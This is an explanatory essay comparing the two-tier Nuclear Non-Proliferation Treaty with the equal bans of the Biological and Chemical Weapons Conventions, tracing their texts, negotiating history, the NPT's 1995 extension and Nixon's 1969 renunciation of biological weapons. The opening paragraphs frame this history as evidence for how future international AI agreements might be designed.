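# Unequal and equal weapons treaties: the NPT compared with the chemical and biological bans, and what this means for AI agreements

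## What do the three treaties require, and of whom?

Three treaties contain most of the international law on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) did so in 1993 and 1997. Almost every country belongs to all three. The BWC and CWC ban biological and chemical weapons for every member, including those that had stockpiles when they joined, while the NPT bans nuclear weapons for most members but lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep theirs.

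The NPT is therefore a two-tier treaty, while the chemical and biological conventions ban those weapons for all their members. Governments negotiating over artificial intelligence face a similar choice between restricting all members of an agreement alike and letting some states hold capabilities denied to the rest. The record of the three treaties is evidence of how each design works out, but the texts need careful reading because some of the NPT's articles are less unequal than its reputation suggests, and others are more unequal.

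### The nuclear treaty

The NPT divides states into two classes. Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

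The definition names no country, but its cut-off date fixed which states could qualify. When the first governments signed on 1 July 1968, the cut-off was already eighteen months past, so no state could still qualify by testing a bomb. China, which first tested in October 1964, was the last to qualify. A state must have both manufactured and exploded a device, so one that had secretly built a bomb by the end of 1966 without exploding it would not qualify. The wording also makes status depend on history rather than present holdings. If Britain scrapped its whole arsenal tomorrow, it would remain a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty and could lawfully build another.

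Article I of the NPT binds only the nuclear-weapon states, which may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Article II binds only the non-nuclear-weapon states, which may not receive nuclear weapons, make them, acquire them in any other way, or seek or accept help in making them. No article gives the five nuclear-weapon states a right to their arsenals. They are permitted to have them because Article I does not contain Article II's ban on making or acquiring nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the five the only countries permitted to possess nuclear weapons. This describes the effect fairly, though many governments would object to the word "permitted" because of the disarmament duty in Article VI.

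Article III also requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept "safeguards" from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. These are the accounting, monitoring and visits by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material into weapons. They must cover all uranium, thorium and plutonium in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The original members had to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, later joiners must begin by the day they join, and each agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The article places no comparable requirement on the nuclear-weapon states, but it prohibits every member from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

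The IAEA's inspection arrangements also depend on a state's status under the NPT. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* distinguishes comprehensive agreements for the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states, "voluntary offer" agreements for its five nuclear-weapon states, and item-specific agreements for countries outside it. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, the five had voluntary offers, and India, Israel and Pakistan had item-specific ones. For the five, the agency could vouch only for material in "selected facilities", and the agreements allow a government to withdraw material from safeguards. Of the 182, 137 had also gone beyond the NPT's requirements by accepting an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more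 places.

Articles IV and VI of the NPT apply to all members. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as the state using it complies with Articles I and II. It also obliges members that are able to help others with civil nuclear technology to do so, with regard for the needs of developing regions. A non-nuclear-weapon state may therefore run reactors, and the treaty's text does not forbid it to enrich uranium, which can also produce material for bombs. Most governments accepted the unequal rules partly in exchange for this access.

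Article VI, the NPT's disarmament clause, commits "each of the Parties" to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. This binds states without nuclear weapons, such as Costa Rica, as much as the United States. Politically, though, Article VI is the nuclear-weapon states' side of the exchange, and summaries such as the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* present it that way. The United Nations describes the NPT as the only multilateral treaty with a binding commitment to disarmament by those states.

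Article VI is also much weaker than Article II. A country that makes a bomb has broken Article II, and inspectors have some chance of catching it. Article VI requires a state to negotiate but sets no date for disarmament. Its only phrase about timing, "at an early date", applies to ending the arms race. It also provides no inspectors and no body to judge whether anyone is negotiating in good faith. Whether the five have complied has long been disputed.

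Two other articles make the classes hard to undo. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block a change to its own status or the admission of a sixth. Article X required the members to decide after twenty-five years how long to extend the treaty, and on 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the two classes have no expiry date.

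Article X of the NPT lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and to the UN Security Council. Iran is considering withdrawal. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described the debate there in mid-November. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that the head of a parliamentary committee said on 23 November that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the authorities.

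### The biological and chemical conventions

The BWC places the same obligations on every member. In Article I each state undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. The ban covers any biological agent or toxin in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", as well as weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* (Pearson, 2004) calls this test the general purpose criterion and treats it as a key element of the convention. The test allows a laboratory to keep a little anthrax for vaccine research but forbids an army to keep a tonne of it for bombs. Because the article doesn't rely on a list of banned germs, it also covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972.

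Article I of the BWC does not mention use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed the use of biological weapons in war, and at their 1996 review conference the BWC's members affirmed that the convention covers use as well, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

Article II required each member to destroy its biological weapons, or divert the material to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the convention's entry into force on 26 March 1975. The heads of all American federal departments certified to President Ford that they had met the deadline of 26 December 1975. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), the review conference has said that states joining later should already have destroyed their weapons by the time they join. As Pearson notes, the BWC "contained no provisions for verification", but a member that suspects another of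 cheating can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate.

Article I of the NPT and Article III of the BWC both forbid weapons transfers "to any recipient whatsoever". Every BWC member makes this promise and also promises to have no biological weapons, whereas in the NPT it is made by five states that keep their nuclear weapons.

The CWC is far longer and relies much less on trust. In Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations to use them, or to help anyone else do what the convention forbids. This rules out keeping nerve gas even for the usual military reasons, to deter a gas attack or retaliate for one. Members may keep toxic chemicals for industry, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against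 chemical attack, so the CWC, like the BWC, defines what is banned by its purpose.

Article IV and the articles around it then take a state that owns chemical weapons through disarmament step by step:

- Within 30 days of becoming bound, the state declares what weapons it has, where they are and how it plans to destroy them.
- It immediately gives inspectors access to check the declaration. From then on it may move the weapons only to a destruction plant, where inspectors and their instruments watch the work.
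- It begins destruction within two years and finishes within ten years of the convention's entry into force, which the Arms Control Association dates to 29 April 1997. The original deadline was therefore 29 April 2007.
- It pays for the destruction and, unless the convention's executive council decides otherwise, for the inspections too.

A state that joins after the ten-year destruction period must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", in an order set by the executive council. Article V applies similar rules to the factories that made the weapons. The one small exemption allows any member to exclude weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

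IDSA (2021), an Indian defence institute, lists eight states that declared chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Russia and the United States held about 95% of the declared total. NACWC, India's authority for the convention, says the total was 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent and that its destruction ended on 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American rocket filled with sarin. That was sixteen years after the original deadline. Still, the two strongest military powers of the Cold War accepted an obligation to destroy all the chemical weapons they had declared, and did so under inspection. No article of the NPT requires them to do the same with their nuclear weapons.

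### The treaties side by side

| | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may possess the weapons | The five nuclear-weapon states | No member | No member |
| Who must disarm, and by when | All members must negotiate on disarmament; no date | Every possessor, by 26 December 1975; later joiners before they join | Every possessor, by 29 April 2007 under the original deadline; later joiners "as soon as possible" |
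| Whom inspectors check | Non-nuclear-weapon states, on all peaceful nuclear material; the five, only where they volunteer | Nobody | Every member: declared weapons, the factories that made them, and the civilian chemical industry |
| Members | 191 | 189, plus four that have signed but not ratified | 193, plus Israel, which has signed but not ratified |

The NPT membership figure comes from the United Nations, the BWC figure from UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, and the CWC figure from *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons*, a page by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention's inspections. The totals are too close for membership alone to show whether states prefer equal rules. Although the NPT divides its members into two classes, it has slightly more members than the BWC.

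Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified the CWC, according to the Arms Control Association. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but the other members have never settled whether the withdrawal took effect, and the UN still counts it among the treaty's 191 parties.

### Nuclear-armed states outside the five

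India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not publicly confirm it. Under the NPT they still count as non-nuclear-weapon states, because none of them meets the definition of a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3). India first tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, all after the cut-off, and Israel has never acknowledged a test. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their weapons do not violate it. North Korea did join, and most governments regard its programme as a violation.

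To join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, India would have to give up its arsenal and open all its peaceful nuclear material to the IAEA. Joining as a recognised nuclear power would require an amendment, with the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers. India did join the CWC, and it declared and destroyed a chemical stockpile under the same articles that bound the United States and Russia. Its case shows that a state can refuse the lower tier of one treaty and accept full disarmament under another. One country's behaviour cannot prove that equal terms made the difference, since chemical weapons also mattered less to India's security than nuclear ones.

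### Legal and practical inequality

A treaty can be unequal in its text or in how states and inspectors apply it, and people who complain about unfair treaties often confuse the two. A simple test for inequality in the text is whether two members' duties would change if they swapped places. If France and Brazil swapped places in the NPT, Brazil would be allowed to build nuclear weapons, while France would have to give up its own and admit inspectors to all its civil nuclear sites. Swapping them in the CWC would not change either country's duties.

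The test needs one refinement, because the CWC also requires more of some members than of others. A state with chemical weapons must declare them, guard them and pay for their destruction. These duties burden any member that has such weapons, and they end once the weapons are destroyed. The NPT's classes depend instead on whether a state had exploded a nuclear device by the end of 1966, and they favour the possessors with no end date. Legal inequality here therefore means a lasting permission for some members to have what the treaty forbids to others.

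Inequality in practice is harder to identify, because one rule may reasonably treat states differently. The IAEA inspects some non-nuclear-weapon states more intensively than others. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its director general explains that the agency estimates how long a country would need to obtain material for a bomb by each possible route. It sorts the routes into those of up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more, and checks the short ones more often and more intensively. A country with enrichment plants therefore gets more inspections than a country with one research reactor. The report calls this a way to "differentiate between States without discrimination". That seems right for the states the method covers, because the criterion is technical and would give the same result for any country with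 the same facilities. But by mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method only to non-nuclear-weapon states, the treaty's lower tier, and had put off deciding how to use it for the five nuclear-weapon states.

Other gaps between text and practice arise because states do not keep their promises. Three non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in June 2025. Iran has one, but the IAEA stopped all its inspection work on the ground there in February 2026, its director general told the agency's board (IAEA, 2026). Under the CWC, states have not always declared all their stocks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria's former government had never declared.

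States can also make an unequal treaty less unequal in practice by doing more than it requires. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors, but all five have let the IAEA into some facilities. The concession is small, since each government chooses the facilities and can withdraw material from them. Any of the five can also end this access without breaking the treaty, whereas a non-nuclear-weapon state that shuts out inspectors breaches Article III.

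## Why did most states accept unequal nuclear rules?

The plan for a treaty with separate duties for states with and without nuclear weapons came from Ireland, a neutral country that had none. Frank Aiken, its minister for external affairs, took the idea to the United Nations in 1958. *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, which draws on declassified papers, reports that American diplomats opposed him at first. O'Driscoll (2024), in *The Aiken factor*, credits Aiken with the resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in 1959, 1960 and 1961. Under the 1961 resolution, states with nuclear weapons would promise not to pass them on or help others build them, and all other states would promise not to receive or build them. These promises did not include disarmament. According to O'Driscoll, Aiken saw that the leading nuclear powers could construct such an agreement and that both superpowers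 would gain from it.

Gibbons (2021) notes that the superpowers took longer to reach that view. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015), a study of how governments negotiated Article VI, traces the delay to NATO. Washington had been planning to share a nuclear force with its allies. It and Moscow had to agree that Washington would give up this plan but NATO would keep its existing nuclear arrangements, and they settled this only in late 1966.

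Resolution 2028 of 19 November 1965, the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), added a condition that the Irish plan lacked: an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Under such a balance, the two groups could still have different obligations. But non-nuclear states could now cite this standard, and a delegate in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, soon used it to argue that a treaty should deal with the causes of proliferation as well as its consequences. India wanted more than balance. It saw states that kept making bombs as part of the problem, even if they never gave any away. India's Permanent Mission to the UN later recalled that in 1965 the country had sought a non-discriminatory treaty on "non-proliferation", "as distinct from non-dissemination".

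### What the non-nuclear states asked for and got

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The drafts contained almost complete versions of what became Articles I and II, but left the article on inspections blank because the superpowers had not agreed on one. The Arms Control Association's *Unmet Promise* points out that nuclear disarmament appeared only in the preamble. Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland, each allied with one of the superpowers, supported the text without reservations. Most other members wanted changes, which are listed in *Disarmament and Related Matters* in the United Nations yearbook for 1967.

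| Demand in 1967 | Who made it | What the 1968 treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament talks as a duty in the articles, not the preamble | Mexico | Article VI, a duty to negotiate in good faith |
| An end to the nuclear powers' own weapons production | India, Romania | No such duty |
| Security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons | Egypt, India, Nigeria, Romania | None; the nuclear powers gave political assurances outside the treaty in 1968 and 1995 |
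| Inspections, introduced gradually, of the nuclear powers' civil plants | Sweden | Compulsory inspections for non-nuclear-weapon states only |
| A right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful uses | Brazil, India | A ban on making them, with access under Article V to the benefits of other states' explosions |
| A limited term | Italy | 25 years, then a decision on extension |

Mexico also wanted the nuclear powers' declarations on peaceful technology moved into the articles, and got this in Article IV.

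The hardest argument was over disarmament. India and Sweden proposed a package in which non-nuclear states would give up the bomb only alongside agreed measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of material for bombs, and cuts in the superpowers' arsenals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that this would make a treaty impossible. Jorge Castañeda, the Mexican ambassador who introduced the wording that became Article VI, agreed, telling the committee that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing any treaty at all. He called his own clause an "imperfect obligation". Sweden's ambassador, Alva Myrdal, eventually conceded that a treaty could hardly oblige states to reach agreements. Sweden then tried, unsuccessfully, to make a lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty.

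The non-nuclear states got regular review conferences instead of a deadline for disarmament. British officials planned to tell the West Germans that these conferences would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear ones. Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Harries finds no answer in the treaty, which gives the conferences no power to penalise anyone.

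The limited term was a more substantial gain. Both superpowers wanted a permanent treaty but had to back down. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) quotes a 1967 Swiss memorandum saying that non-nuclear states could not take responsibility for "tying their hands indefinitely". Italy's ambassador called a permanent treaty an "iron corset" and asked for a steel one that could bend.

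On 12 June 1968, the UN General Assembly voted 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions, to adopt *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), the resolution that sent the finished text to governments. Argentina, Brazil and Algeria abstained. In committee, the sponsors had weakened the resolution's wording from "endorses" the treaty to "commends" it. Support was therefore wide but not enthusiastic. There are three competing explanations for it: restraint among neighbours, the bargain over disarmament and technology, and pressure from the superpowers.

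### Restraint among neighbours

Suppose two rival states would each rather that neither had nuclear weapons than that both did, but each fears being the only one without them. Without a treaty, both may build bombs that neither much wanted. A treaty with inspections lets each state make its restraint depend on the other's. On this view, the treaty's inequality is secondary, because a country worried mainly about its neighbor gains from the neighbor's promise whether or not Britain keeps its nuclear-armed submarines.

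Harries thinks this decided the matter for most governments, which disliked the injustice but feared further proliferation more. It fits the behaviour of states like Sweden, which lost the argument over disarmament but still preferred a treaty to none. It also helps explain why India refused to join. The NPT allowed China, India's neighbour and rival, to keep nuclear weapons, so joining would have restrained India but not China.

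Some contemporaries doubted the argument that the Irish plan would reassure potential nuclear powers about their neighbours. Edward Prince, an American embassy official, thought this a "pious but wholly unrealistic hope", given regimes such as Communist China's. A strict version of the theory would also not predict that Egypt would join the NPT in the 1980s while Israel stayed outside.

Many members, though, gave up almost nothing by making the promise. According to Craig and colleagues, 28 states joined between 1980 and 1989, and only two of them, Egypt and Spain, had ever been suspected of wanting nuclear weapons. The treaty's membership is therefore larger than the number of governments that gave up something they valued to join.

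### The bargain

Most states joined even though the nuclear powers offered weak terms, which suggests that civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament were not their main reasons. They accepted an Article VI with no deadline, and their own duties did not lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* likewise treats disarmament as an "ancillary issue" in a treaty about stopping the spread of weapons.

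Governments also had to defend the treaty at home. In March 1967 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador that it was hard to create a political climate in which nations "appeared to sign on to third-class nuclear status". American allies complained about this as much as non-aligned states did. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty a new Versailles. Japan and Italy accepted that the treaty could not contain specific disarmament measures, but wanted a general commitment to disarmament in recognition of what they were giving up. Harries thinks that getting enough signatures would have been exceptionally difficult, perhaps impossible, without Article VI, which commits parties to pursue disarmament negotiations.

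Article VI thus made the treaty defensible, but states wanted it for other reasons. West Germany and Japan are the clearest examples. While both publicly asked for disarmament commitments, West Germany was pressing Washington for a bigger say in NATO's nuclear defence and Japan was negotiating over American nuclear protection. That protection, which the treaty's text does not mention, mattered more to their security than Article VI did.

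### Superpower pressure

Some writers see the NPT as a cartel, in which the states that had the bomb forced everyone else to do without it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines this view of the treaty with the view of it as a bargain. It uses a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each state's best choice depends on what the others do.

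In the model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, and they will comply voluntarily if they expect others to. A minority want the bomb whatever the consequences. If these "spoilers" get it, states that complied are worse off than their rivals and have reason to reconsider. Someone therefore has to stop the spoilers, and only the superpowers can. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so they can manage it only if spoilers are few, which means the treaty's terms have to be good enough to keep most states willing. Neither superpower will coerce spoilers alone, because the other could exploit its efforts. For instance, if Washington punished an ally for seeking the bomb, Moscow might befriend that ally. So the two have to agree to restrain their own clients as well as each other's. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the superpowers arranged it in private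 and to other states' disadvantage.

In this account, the superpowers could have done so in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in letting selected friends have nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after France became a difficult ally within NATO and China broke with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman tested the model on records of the treaty's negotiation and on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They found support for it and concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation.

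The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputed parts of this in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a set of reviews of the article and related work. Nuti thinks the superpowers cooperated because the Soviet Union had caught up in the arms race, leaving both sides vulnerable and anxious to settle the status quo in Europe. Moscow's main concern was West Germany, not China. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said outright that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. This changes the explanation of why the superpowers colluded, but not of how they did it.

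Nuti's evidence that the superpowers enforced the rules selectively is more damaging. The Soviet Union declined to criticise India's test in 1974, when West Germany had already signed the NPT and India was a useful counterweight to China. The United States put aside its objections to Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. If members stayed in the treaty only because they expected the superpowers to stop other states from building bombs, some should have left after such cases. None did, which suggests that many had never been close to wanting a bomb.

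The dates when states joined help to separate the explanations. Well over 100 joined within a dozen years of 1968, when superpowers that pushed a non-aligned government too hard risked driving it to the other side. Another 51 joined in the 1990s, including many new countries and some long-standing critics. The Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales attributed his country's accession partly to "strong pressure" from the United States, by then the only superpower. Brazil had called the treaty discriminatory for decades but joined in 1998, under international pressure and with the prospect of closer relations with Washington. Pressure and inducements therefore explain the late and reluctant members much better than the early majority. Coe and Vaynman's model makes roughly the same distinction, and this seems the best reading of the evidence.

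They built the model for a world with two superpowers, and it is less clear what happens with one or three. Craig and colleagues argue that American dominance after the Cold War made enforcement easier because a state under pressure no longer had a rival bloc to turn to. That period may be over. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime relied on.

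### The permanent extension of 1995

Members met in New York from 17 April 1995 to decide what would follow the treaty's 25-year term. They could extend the treaty indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The United States wanted an unconditional, indefinite extension, which needed at least 87 votes, according to the Washington Institute's *President Mubarak's Visit and the Middle East Nuclear Debate* (1995).

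The alternatives to indefinite extension would have left the treaty's future open. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, non-aligned states proposed two versions of a 25-year rollover in September 1994, one with a vote of the members and one without. At the conference, Indonesia argued for rolling 25-year periods, Nigeria for a single fixed term and Venezuela for five years. Indonesia's government warned that an indefinite extension would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots.

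The United States had prepared thoroughly. It got the meeting moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states had missions and could attend, and sent a delegation of 58 led by Vice President Al Gore. President Clinton sent "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico. The secretary of state pointed out that a US aid package had just saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Egypt had said it would not support an indefinite extension unless Israel joined the treaty. US officials lobbied the other Arab governments separately, and in late March the Arab League decided to take no common position, which freed most of its members to vote with the United States.

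The conference agreed to the indefinite extension by consensus, and adopted three other texts as part of the package:

- a stronger review process, with three preparatory meetings before each review conference and a mandate to make specific recommendations, including on disarmament;
- a statement of principles and objectives, which called for a treaty banning nuclear tests, another banning the production of material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals;
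- a resolution urging a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which Arab states wanted as a way of putting pressure on Israel.

People still disagree about whether this was a fair exchange. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, presented the extension as a collective commitment to move towards a world without nuclear weapons. Miguel Marín-Bosch, the Mexican ambassador, thought his side had "squandered a unique opportunity". Craig and colleagues agree with Marín-Bosch, because none of the disarmament pledges was legally binding or enforceable, whereas the extension was permanent and unconditional. They are clearly right about the legal exchange. But American pressure only partly explains the result, because many non-nuclear states also wanted the lasting assurance about their neighbours that a permanent treaty gave them.

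When the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995, members without nuclear weapons lost the prospect of another vote. As long as the treaty could expire, the nuclear powers had a reason to keep the other members satisfied. That leverage had limits, since a state that let the treaty lapse would have freed its own neighbours to arm, and the approaching vote had not prevented review conferences in 1980 and 1990 from ending without agreement. A series of fixed terms would still have forced the nuclear powers to ask for renewal periodically. Since 1995, dissatisfied members have had few options besides withholding consensus at a review conference or leaving the treaty. At the 2026 conference many of them asked for specific, dated disarmament commitments, and the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* reports that the final draft contained none.

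## Why were biological and chemical weapons banned for everyone, but not nuclear weapons?

The United Nations at first treated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons alike. In January 1946 the General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", and two years later a UN commission put chemical and biological weapons in that class. In 1968 the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which had just finished negotiating the NPT, added chemical and biological weapons to its agenda (Bernauer, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1990). Within four years, the governments that had written the two-tier NPT produced a ban on biological weapons that applied the same rules to every member.

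The usual explanation is that great powers accept an equal ban only on weapons they can do without. Whether they can do without a weapon depends on its military utility, or how much it helps its owner win wars or deter attack compared with the alternatives. A weapon that could kill everyone in a city adds little to the power of a government that already has hydrogen bombs, but a lot to one that has only rifles and artillery. The explanation concerns utility to the strongest states because nobody can force them to disarm.

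The argument is circular if the only evidence that a weapon was dispensable is that its owners gave it up. A fair test must allow for results that would count against the explanation, such as a great power scrapping a weapon that its generals considered vital. It also needs evidence of what governments thought of the weapon before they decided. Such evidence exists for the American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, because the US government has declassified many of the records.

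### Nixon's decision in 1969

By the late 1960s the United States could have waged germ warfare on a large scale. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks. The stockpile contained anthrax, tularemia and botulinum toxin, which kill, and four agents intended to make people too ill to fight, according to *Biological warfare* (Tucker, 2000), a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme.

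President Nixon's new administration reviewed the programme in 1969. In a top-secret summary that October, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Commanders could not confidently predict the effects or confine them to the target. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, biological weapons would probably be redundant alongside nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also too slow for retaliation, because a government would have to detect the attack, deliver its own germs and then wait for people to fall ill.

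Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American arms control agency, had made much the same point about delay to senators in April. In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), he explained that symptoms appear one to a few days after a biological attack, so armies did not generally consider germs for the battlefield. The nerve gas sarin, by contrast, kills within seconds.

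The NSC staff set out four options for the biological programme.

| Option | The staff's assessment | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | Unacceptable political costs and no military advantage to offset them | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Keep only agents that incapacitate | High political costs; useful, if at all, for striking first at poorly equipped "third world" forces | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
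| Research for both attack and defence | High political costs; doubtful value in attack | Nobody, except possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Research for defence only | The threat did not require a capability to attack | The defence secretary's office and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs |

Only the Joint Chiefs, who head the armed services, opposed a purely defensive programme, and the staff were unsure what the Chiefs wanted instead. The United States could support a British draft treaty banning biological weapons only if it chose the defensive option.

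The staff treated lethal chemical weapons differently. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agent, including 13,000 tons of mustard gas that the defence secretary's office wanted to destroy. The case for keeping the rest depended on the possibility of a war in Europe in which Soviet forces used gas but neither side used nuclear weapons. Soldiers under gas attack have to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. If they can reply with gas, the attackers have to wear protective gear too.

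The staff noticed that supporters of this argument had not explained what gas would add once nuclear weapons were in use, or how likely a war with gas but no nuclear weapons was. Some officials also thought that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack, and that the nuclear threat would be more believable if America had no gas to reply with. The defence secretary's office still recommended keeping the ability to retaliate with gas. Minutes published by the Nixon Library (2019) show that the senior officials reviewing the options asked for a definition of an adequate ability to retaliate with chemical weapons.

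American forces were already using tear gas in Vietnam. The NSC staff wrote that combining it with lethal weapons made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties, and the administration insisted on keeping it. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 to adopt a definition of chemical weapons that included tear gas and herbicides, with the United States, Australia and Portugal opposed. According to Bernauer, the dispute delayed American ratification of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war, until 1975.

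In a single review, then, the administration gave up the weapons it thought useless, kept those it thought might be useful, and defended the ones it was using every day. This is good evidence for the military-utility explanation, because the president, the year and the public mood were the same in all three cases and so cannot explain the difference.

Nixon gave the public other reasons in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), delivered on 25 November. He said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The United States would give up all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate, and confine its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended this commitment to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. On chemical weapons,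 he promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones.

### Why Britain and America separated germs from gas

Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons before Nixon's decision. According to Hansard's *Chemical and biological warfare*, it submitted a working paper to the Geneva committee in August 1968 and, on 10 July 1969, a draft convention to ban the use, production and possession of biological weapons. Fred Mulley, the disarmament minister, told the House of Commons that starting with biological weapons was likely to bring faster progress (Hansard 1969). Only Canada had endorsed the British draft before Nixon did in November.

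American officials were also separating chemical from biological weapons at home. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to drop the abbreviation "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two separate programmes (State Department, Office of the Historian, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). Nixon agreed, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told the government to refer instead to a "Chemical Warfare Program" and a "Biological Research Program". Tucker suspects that Nixon hoped renouncing biological weapons would deflect criticism of the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, while leaving him free to modernise the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon.

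The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned states opposed a separate biological treaty and wanted one convention on both biological and chemical weapons. Many governments feared that a biological treaty would never lead to a chemical one.

Western governments officially defended separating the biological and chemical bans on grounds of verification. Britain and the United States argued that a state that secretly broke a biological ban would gain little military advantage, so the ban needed no strict inspections. Secret stocks of nerve gas could matter in a war, so a chemical ban would need inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet bloc refused to admit them. Bernauer advises some scepticism about this argument, because military officers still valued chemical weapons and did not want to give them up.

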